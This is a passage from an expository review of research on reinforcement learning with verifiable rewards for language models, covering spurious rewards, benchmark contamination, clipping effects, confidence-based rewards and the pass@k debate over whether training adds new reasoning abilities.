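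Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, provide some evidence for this. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on probability problems. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables that influence one another and asks how likely each value of one variable is, for example after another variable has been observed. An answer must be within 0.01 of the correct one to earn the accuracy reward. In their main evaluation, the researchers left out problems that a model could get right while ignoring the observation.

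Before training, all three models tried to calculate the answer. Afterwards, the 3-billion-parameter model mostly gave an answer with no calculation, much like the model in the subsequence task. The larger two still calculated, but they more often eliminated the variables one or two at a time instead of writing one large sum over all the other variables. If the ten variables form a chain, finding the probability that the last one is "yes" takes a sum of 512 products with one large sum, or nine sums of two products when eliminating one variable at a time. The larger models also made fewer mistakes in the derivations, such as treating two variables as independent when they weren't.

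The verifier applied the same standard to all three models, so the difference came from what they could do before training. The smallest model's calculations had rarely led to a right answer, so writing them out brought almost no reward. Lu and colleagues suggest that training moved the larger models away from long sums because these gave more opportunities for error. Training favored shorter walks for the same reason in the chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues.

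These descriptions of the working come from another language model, o4-mini, which classified 80 solutions for each type of question. It agreed with one of the researchers on the strategy in 37 of 40 cases and on whether there were errors in 25 of 30. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if one variable had been different. On these, the researchers saw no model try the standard method before or after training.

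Model size does not fully explain the difference, however. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stopped writing out its working on the subsequence problems but kept doing so on the probability problems. This is probably because the length of a subsequence is a small whole number, which a rough estimate often gets right, while an estimate of a probability is rarely accurate to two decimal places.

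## Gains from random, wrong or self-generated rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is random or favors wrong answers. A verifier that accepts answers at random is equally likely to accept right and wrong ones, so its Youden's index is zero, and the formula of Rad and colleagues predicts that training on it changes nothing. A verifier that accepts only wrong answers should make a model worse. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with each kind of reward, and its accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points both times.

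### Five rewards

They trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers to each problem, and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1 between runs. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| the right answer | 29.1 |
| the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
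| a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip | 21.4 |
| any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the training problems where the base model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest this helped because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound. The model also had to state a readable answer to get any reward.

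Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards. OLMo2-7B made a large gain only with the true reward.

The gains also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 AIME, the random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, compared with 15.3 for the true reward. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model's training data, the alternatives to the true reward changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

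### A habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of them, although it couldn't run the code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, it wrote a short program, supplied the correct output itself (10.816653826391969) and then answered 3√13. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. With most of the rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 training steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%.

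If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, a rise in the share of code from 65% to 95% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59%. That increase is a little under half of the gain from random rewards, so the model must have improved in other ways too. Shao and colleagues mention that it also repeated itself less.

The researchers tested the explanation by changing the habit directly. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they gave it only to answers without Python. Under the same restriction, the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, but less well on harder tests. The habit therefore explains the gains from the format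 reward better than those from the wrong-answer reward.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 61.5% of those without. When training changed its style, nearly all of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped writing code.

### How a coin flip can favour common answers

Unlike a reward for format, a random reward doesn't depend on the answer. The average advantage is therefore zero, and without further complications so is the average update. This holds even when most of the rewarded answers are correct, because most of the penalized answers are then correct too.

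Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining push to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch can change the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For a token with advantage *A*, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

If *A* is positive, the upward push on the token stops once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. If *A* is negative, the downward push stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Averaging over random rewards leaves a push on ρ of

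$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho \le 1+\epsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

where μ is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size.

In these experiments, ε was 0.2. A token that starts with a probability of 0.02 is therefore pushed down if its probability rises above 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so its probability can keep drifting upwards. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already did most often, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing Python.

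Random rewards raised both accuracy and the share of responses containing code when clipping was used, but produced no reliable improvement without it. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of clipping, because two of the three ways of removing it also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third only deleted the clipping limit, and some of those runs reached high accuracy by chance.

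The leftover push is also zero while a token stays within its limits, so its strength depends on how often tokens leave them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, lists a competing account in which the push is too small to carry a signal and the strength of the base model matters more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly lowers entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, and that lower entropy is not enough to improve accuracy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it.

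Whatever the mechanism is, very little reward is enough to trigger the improvement. Random rewards still helped when each answer had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward. At that rate, only about one of the 64 problems in a batch has any rewarded answer, and the rest produce no update.

### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to contamination. They gave models the beginning of a test problem to complete. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly, which asks how many such *n* make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different problem.

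With the first 60% of each problem as the prompt, the models reproduced the rest word for word at these rates:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, another American competition | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Reasoning can hardly explain that, since the missing part often contains the actual question. The table matches Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME but little gain on the 2025 AIME.

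To test the rewards on problems that could not have leaked, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. Many of the answers have long decimals, so the model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers gave partial credit instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

where *a* is the model's answer and *b* the right one. An answer of 8,580 earns about half the reward if the right answer is 8,586.

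With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on expressions of 5 and 10 steps, and ended up scoring higher than the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on the 5-step expressions, which faded on the 10-step ones. An inverted reward quickly ruined the model's arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. The memorization is hard to doubt, but the arithmetic test doesn't isolate its effect, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in other ways. For example, writing Python is probably less useful when nothing runs the code and the output is a long decimal that the model has never seen. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy when the numbers in common benchmark problems change,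 which recalling the old answers can't explain. When the story in the problems changed, the model stopped writing code. It seems to have learned familiar types of problem as well as particular answers.

The clipping and memorization explanations overlap. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours tokens the model already finds likely, but think these tokens belong to memorized solutions on MATH-500.

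A gain can also be partly real even when the test problems have leaked into the training data. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* compares models with and without test problems planted in their pretraining data. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made the leaked material resurface. Fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning also raised them on similar tests that had not leaked.

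### Looking for the memory inside the model

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at only 49.4%, which is strange if it had memorized so many answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that training on uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of working problems out. They examined a version of the model that Shao and colleagues had trained.

Their first evidence is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For an answer of *T* tokens, it is

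$$\left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer's *t*-th token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. During training with rewards for wrong answers, the perplexity of the right answers to MATH-500 problems fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the problem, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. The answer came straight after the problem in this test, so improvements in the written working can't explain the fall.

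To find where this happens, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy this recovered. Copying from the feed-forward blocks, which researchers often describe as a model's store of facts, recovered more than copying from the attention blocks. Recovery was high through layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. It was high in earlier layers too, so the case for layers 18–20 also rests on other measurements, such as one showing that the internal states for leaked problems and for others diverge fastest in those layers.

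On MATH-500 problems that Yan and colleagues classed as leaked, the untrained model scored 78% and the trained model scored 98%. Restoring the original parameters in the feed-forward blocks of layers 18–20 cut the trained model's score to 86%, removing 12 of the 20 points that training had added. The untrained model's score is surprisingly high, because the researchers had defined leaked problems as ones that it got wrong and the trained model got right. Many of its original failures may have come from chance or formatting.

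They then strengthened or weakened ten neurons in a layer. In layer 18, this raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by up to 4.4 points or lowered it by up to 3.8, with no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. These changes are small compared with a gain of more than 20 points. The researchers had chosen the neurons partly because they promoted the tokens of the right answer, so strengthening them might help the model produce a calculated answer as well as a remembered one.

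A more selective test weakened neurons in layer 19 only when a classifier flagged a problem as leaked. The model then failed 19 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that it had solved only after training. The classifier flagged no problems from LiveMathBench or the 2025 AIME. This is decent evidence that some of the new answers depend on a memory circuit, but the model still solved the other 109 problems.

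MinervaMath is harder to explain with this theory. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because scores on it changed so much, and restoring layers 18–20 cut accuracy on its supposedly leaked problems from 88% to 72%. Yet in the completion test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems. Either the model remembers answers to problems whose wording it can't complete, or these layers do more than retrieve leaked answers.

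On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, and it rose on the same problems whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suspect that the model learned to write its solutions in the expected format.

### Starting scores that were too low

If training mainly teaches format, a better prompt should have a similar effect. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported for models before training. They compared these with official or standardized scores for the same models. Most of the papers had understated the starting score so much that the effect of training was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under proper testing.

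Ordinary evaluation mistakes can have this effect, such as using the wrong prompt format or sampling temperature, cutting answers off too early, or failing to recognize a right answer in an unexpected place. Chandak and colleagues concede that some of the official scores come from prompts with worked examples, so comparing them with scores from plain prompts isn't entirely fair. But they argue that training which improves reasoning should at least raise scores more than adding a few examples to the prompt does.

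Shao and colleagues supply a striking case themselves. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Added to the 49.4% starting score, their various gains come to:

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| default prompt, no training | 49.4% |
| opening sentence about Python, no training | 64.4% |
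| meaningless prompt, no training | about 69% |
| random rewards | about 71% |
| true rewards | about 79% |

A meaningless prompt therefore produced two thirds of the gain from true rewards without changing any parameters, and random rewards beat it by only about 2 points. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues removed the chat template, the standard wrapping that marks a user's message, the untrained model did much better and most of the apparent gain from training disappeared.

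### Rewarding the model's own confidence

A model can also supply its own reward. Zhang and colleagues, in *No Free Lunch*, tried three rewards based on confidence. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where *U* is the uniform distribution over tokens and |*y*| is the length of the answer. The other two are the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer and the negative of the average entropy at each token. Zhang and colleagues prove that all three push entropy down, two of them under simplifying assumptions about the policy.

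Making a model more certain raises its accuracy on some problems and lowers it on others. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, making it more certain can raise its accuracy to 100%. If the shares are reversed, its accuracy falls to zero. Rewarding the most common answer has the same weakness.

In the experiments, scores usually rose for about 20 steps and then fell. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty as the reward:

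| Training steps | MATH-500 score | Right answers in any format | Right answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 58.3% | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 52.6% | 261 | 261 |
| 80 | 45.4% | – | – |

(Zhang and colleagues print 235 as the total of right answers at step 40, but their own breakdown and the score of 52.6% both give 261. They seem to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

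The early gain came entirely from formatting. At step 20 the model found no more right answers than before training, but it put nearly all of them in the required box. After that, it began to find fewer right answers. With the other two rewards, the model's training collapsed within 40 steps.

Zhang and colleagues describe the change as a move from underconfidence to overconfidence. Before training, on a problem about how far to rotate a regular pentagon before it matches its original position, Qwen3-1.7B switched between 72 and 360 degrees until it reached its length limit. After 40 steps with the entropy reward, it checked its reasoning briefly and answered 72. After 80 steps, on a problem about polynomials, it added up 5*x* + 7*x* − 12*x* − 8*x* − 5*x* as −5*x* instead of −13*x* and gave the result without checking. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became rarer during training,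 which fits this account but doesn't prove that their decline caused the errors.

Instruction-tuned models gained little or nothing. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 63.6% to 49.6% on MATH-500 over 80 steps of training on self-certainty. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's low initial entropy. To test this, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the tuned model started with higher entropy and improved, while those with 20% or more started with lower entropy and barely improved. But the mixtures differ in more than entropy. Those with more of the tuned model probably also follow the required format better, which leaves less for early training to fix.

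The later decline isn't universal either. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500 over 80 steps, while its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 50.0% to 30.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its strong knowledge of mathematics. Leaked problems could also help explain the gains on MATH-500, given what Wu and colleagues found in the larger version of the model. On GSM8K the model started at only 26.5%, far below the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B's 64.9%, so much of its improvement there was probably due to format.

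### What a gain in one model family can show

No single explanation covers all these results. Contamination best explains why random rewards helped so much more on old tests than on the 2025 AIME. The coding habit explains why a sentence about Python could raise scores without training but lowered Llama's. Format accounts for the early gains from confidence rewards and probably for the small gains on LiveMathBench. Clipping could explain how random rewards reinforce any of these, but the evidence is weaker.

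Later results make it harder to treat the whole effect as peculiar to Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two types of logic task, even though the model almost never writes code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that contained random tokens and an instruction to solve the maths problem and put the answer on a marked line, but no actual problem. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction gave a sharply different result. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

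The random-token prompts contained no problem that the model could have practised or recalled during training, but the model may have learned to use their format. The instruction may also have brought out a skill that the model had but seldom used.

A gain of 20 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is therefore very weak evidence that a new training method works, because random rewards produce a similar gain. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including uninformative rewards as controls. The controls are probably more useful, because random rewards can also raise the scores of Llama and OLMo models in some setups. If a method beats random rewards on the same model, with the same prompt and on problems newer than the model's training data, it has at least taught the model something that random rewards didn't.

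Many of the experiments described earlier also used Qwen models. Leaked answers can't explain results on freshly generated puzzles, such as the chains of equations or the activity schedules. But habits from pretraining, such as writing unused Python in the subsequence task, can still influence those results.

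## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the skill it brings out must have been in the model already. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that correct rewards also mostly bring out skill the model already had. They found that a base model usually solves more problems than its trained version if both get enough tries.

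### One try and many

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and sampled up to 1,024 answers to each problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 tries.

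Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
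| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

From step 150 to step 450, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. Most of the fall in pass@256 on new problems also came during these steps. By then the model was probably learning the training problems themselves, so part of the narrowing may be ordinary overfitting. There was hardly any narrowing at step 150, and five other algorithms ended between 2.1 points below the base model's pass@256 and 0.6 points above it. It is clearer that none of the six algorithms raised pass@256 much, although all of them more than doubled pass@1.

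The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After RLVR, it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and the model it was trained from had solved 19 of them.

With so many tries, the base model could have solved some of the mathematics problems by lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning on the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems (they set aside a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model had at least one for four of six. The sample is small, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and a wrong program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck.

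A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved clearly more problems than the original at every number of tries, so the size of the network doesn't explain the ceiling.

### What would count as new

In a strict sense, no training can add a solution that the base model could not have written, because a language model gives every token, and therefore every correct solution, a probability above zero. The abstract of *On the Limits of RLVR* reports a proof that RLVR mostly preserves the base model's support, meaning the set of outputs with non-zero probability. If that set contains every possible text, preserving it does not exclude any solution.

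It is useful to compare models by how many tries they need to solve a problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a practical test that counts an ability as new if the trained model solves problems that the base model never solved in the same large number of tries.

Even this test cannot distinguish a new method from better execution of an old one. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. It completes all ten about six times in a million, so 1,024 tries would solve only 0.6% of such problems. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model succeeds 60% of the time on the first try. It now solves problems that it almost never solved in 1,024 tries, although it has only become more reliable at steps it already knew.

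### Training for longer

In the 2025 ProRL project, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA answered that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a model from the same series, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took roughly 16,000 GPU hours.

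Such long training is difficult mainly because the model settles on a narrow range of answers and stops exploring. NVIDIA's team sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and raised the upper clipping limit so that rare tokens could gain probability faster. They also kept a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. This penalty would eventually have prevented further change, so they periodically replaced the reference with the current model. Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

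*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this training changed which questions a model can solve. It compared ProRL models with their starting model, allowing up to 16,384 tries per question on some tasks. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied contamination, and four of its members had worked on ProRL.) Out of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

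Losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one, which chance alone doesn't explain. Chance would produce some of both, since a question that a model solves once in several thousand tries may or may not show up as solved. Losses also exceeded gains for every other trained model in the main comparison, though the numbers were small at 14 billion parameters.

The effects of one training run varied widely between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, first-try accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but both the base and trained models solved every problem when given 2,048 tries. In counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% on the first try against the base model's 4%, but 30% against 40% with 1,024 tries. On three other tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 points, the first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of tries. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside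 mathematics.

Some comparisons at very large *k* mean little, partly because random guessing would solve more than 99.9% of AIME problems within 8,192 tries. With that many tries on the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can affect their counts.

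They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, accuracy on the first try was 40.8% after reinforcement learning and 36.0% after supervised fine-tuning. With 256 tries, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of problems, the base model 63.2% and the model trained by reinforcement learning 55.2%. So further training on that data does not inevitably reduce coverage.

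### Scoring the working as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability because it counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, is estimated the same way but counts a correct answer only if its chain of thought is accurate and complete.

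They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 tries. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each answer several times, and they combined its verdicts under lenient, majority and strict rules. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every number of tries on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 test, whose problems were published after the base model's training data was collected.

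The difference was much smaller on MATH-500 and the AMC, because the base model could already solve most of those problems with sound reasoning within a few tries. There was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suspect that the training problems, all mathematics with whole-number answers, were too unlike Minerva's.

The result depends on the judge. The researchers checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand, but a judge that requires complete working may reject a terse solution whose reasoning is sound. If base models skip more steps than trained ones, part of the gap is a difference in how fully they write out their solutions.

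Wen and colleagues add a theorem that GRPO favours sound reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound working leads to a right answer, β the same probability for flawed working, and $p_c$ the share of answers with sound working. In large groups, the average advantage of sound working is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. This is positive if α is greater than β, which the theorem assumes.

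The assumption is about averages, so it can hold while a shortcut spreads. Suppose sound working succeeds 80% of the time, so α is 0.8. Of the attempts with flawed working, nine tenths are aimless and succeed 10% of the time, and the other tenth use a shortcut that always succeeds. Then β is only 0.19, and sound working becomes more common. But the shortcut spreads faster, and as it displaces the aimless attempts, β rises until it exceeds α and the theorem no longer applies. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could reinforce flawed reasoning where their assumption fails. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed working.

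### The price of a gain in pass@1

Liu offers a mathematical reason why base models overtake trained ones. In this theory, a model is a mix of strategies that it shares across all prompts. If strategy *j* has weight $w_j$ and solves prompt *x* with probability $q_{xj}$, the model solves that prompt with probability

$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\, q_{xj}$$

Training multiplies each strategy's weight by $e^{\tau f}$, where *f* is the strategy's average success over the prompts and τ is training time, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. The odds formula given earlier follows from this rule, which Liu calls an exponential tilt. Because the weights add up to one, one strategy's weight can grow only if another's shrinks.

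Take four prompts. Strategy A always solves the first three and never the fourth, while strategy B solves only the fourth. A succeeds on 75% of prompts and B on 25%, so training shifts weight towards A:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.625 | 0.997 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.725 | 0.890 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.745 | 0.787 |

At 95/5, the model solves the fourth prompt on only one try in twenty, and has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen tries. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 3 onwards. Moving to 75/25 achieves half of the possible gain in pass@1 and barely lowers pass@16, while the last step in the table raises pass@1 by 2 points and lowers pass@16 by 10.

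This result depends on a condition Liu calls "exclusive specialization", in which each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the prompts. Any change in the mix of strategies takes weight from at least one of them, which lowers success on the prompts that only that strategy can solve. Every change that raises pass@1 therefore also lowers success on some prompt.

Exclusive specialization is sufficient for this result but not necessary. The exact condition is that one can give every prompt a positive price $y_x$ so that all strategies earn the same total:

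$$\sum_x y_x\, q_{xj} = \mu \quad \text{for every } j$$

In the example, a weight of 1 for each of the first three prompts and 3 for the fourth gives both strategies a total of 3. Every mix of A and B also totals 3, so a weighted gain on the first three prompts always comes with an equal weighted loss on the fourth. If no such weights exist, some change in the mix improves results on at least one prompt without worsening them on any other.

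### When the base model does not overtake

For the base model to overtake the trained one at large *k*, training must lower success on the hardest prompts, because they account for nearly all the remaining failures. A loss on an easier prompt isn't enough. Liu proves that training does lower success on the hardest prompts if the strategies that can solve them all have below-average success in the base model. Training then makes the model less likely to use any of these strategies, so the base model does better at all sufficiently large *k*.

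Suppose there is also a fifth prompt, which A solves one time in ten and B never solves. This is now the hardest prompt, and training shifts the model toward A, the strategy that solves it. Moving from 50/50 to 60/40 makes the fourth prompt harder, but the trained model stays ahead at every *k*. Moving to 80/20 makes the curves cross twice. The base model leads from four to eight tries, and the trained model leads from nine tries on. Liu proves an upper limit on the number of crossings and constructs cases with up to six. A researcher who stops at a moderate *k* may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about larger values.

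In another of Liu's counterexamples, each of three strategies is the best at one prompt, but the third is good at everything:

| Prompt | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A model that uses method A 60% of the time and method B 40% solves the three prompts 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. Switching entirely to method C raises these rates to 96%, 96% and 100%, so the average rises by about 17 points and no prompt's solve rate falls. If general methods are like C, training can favour them without the losses Liu describes.

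### How far the theorem reaches

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve and can only move the model along a frontier. This follows from Liu's setup, which fixes the strategies and their success rates in advance, so the model cannot learn a new strategy or get better at one it already has. The theorem is therefore not evidence that such learning doesn't happen.

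Success rates do seem to change in practice. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 study that separated planning, execution and verification in mathematics. Reinforcement learning mainly made the models more reliable at executing solutions to problems they already knew how to solve, while weak planning limited them on more novel problems.

Liu did not train any models either, but used published scores for Qwen2.5-7B at five values of *k*. On competition problems, the version trained with GRPO was 14.9 points ahead of the base model at one try, 3.0 points ahead at 64 and 0.8 points behind at 256. On MATH-500, the curves did not cross within 256 tries. Both patterns fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations, including overfitting, which the step-by-step results of Yue and colleagues suggest.

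Even in Liu's model, a general method can become dominant from a very small initial weight. Suppose the base model in the four-prompt example also has a strategy that solves every prompt, with a weight of one in a million. The tilt would make its weight equal to A's after about nine times as much training as the shift from 50/50 to 95/5 takes. But the tilt describes training on exact averages. A real model would have to sample the strategy before training could reinforce it, and would probably never do so at a weight of one in a million.

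In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) collected solutions written by base models and tracked how each update in real training runs changed the probability of the correct ones. As training went on, learning to solve some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. Pass@256, averaged over four benchmarks, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Stronger interference between problems correlated with larger falls in pass@k.

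Training could only reward solutions that the model sampled, so most of the reinforcement went to problems that the base model already solved often. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on problems with a low success rate, and added a penalty for forgetting earlier behaviour, pass@k at large *k* rose throughout training. Some individual problems may still have become harder for the model, as Liu's theorem would predict, but the choice of training problems evidently affects whether overall coverage shrinks.

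### Putting known skills together

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from invented tasks, where researchers control what the model knew beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model string functions by ordinary next-token training. One function might reverse a string and another might repeat its last letter. The model knew each function separately but had never seen them combined. For example, reversing "abc" and then repeating the last letter gives "cbaa".

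Reinforcement learning on problems that combined functions taught the model to solve combinations it had not seen, including ones that nested more functions than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model very good at those functions, but it still could not combine them.

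In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic results come from testing on tasks where the base model already does well when given many tries, which leaves few problems that only the trained model could solve. This explanation fits the ProRL results, where most of the newly solved questions were outside mathematics.

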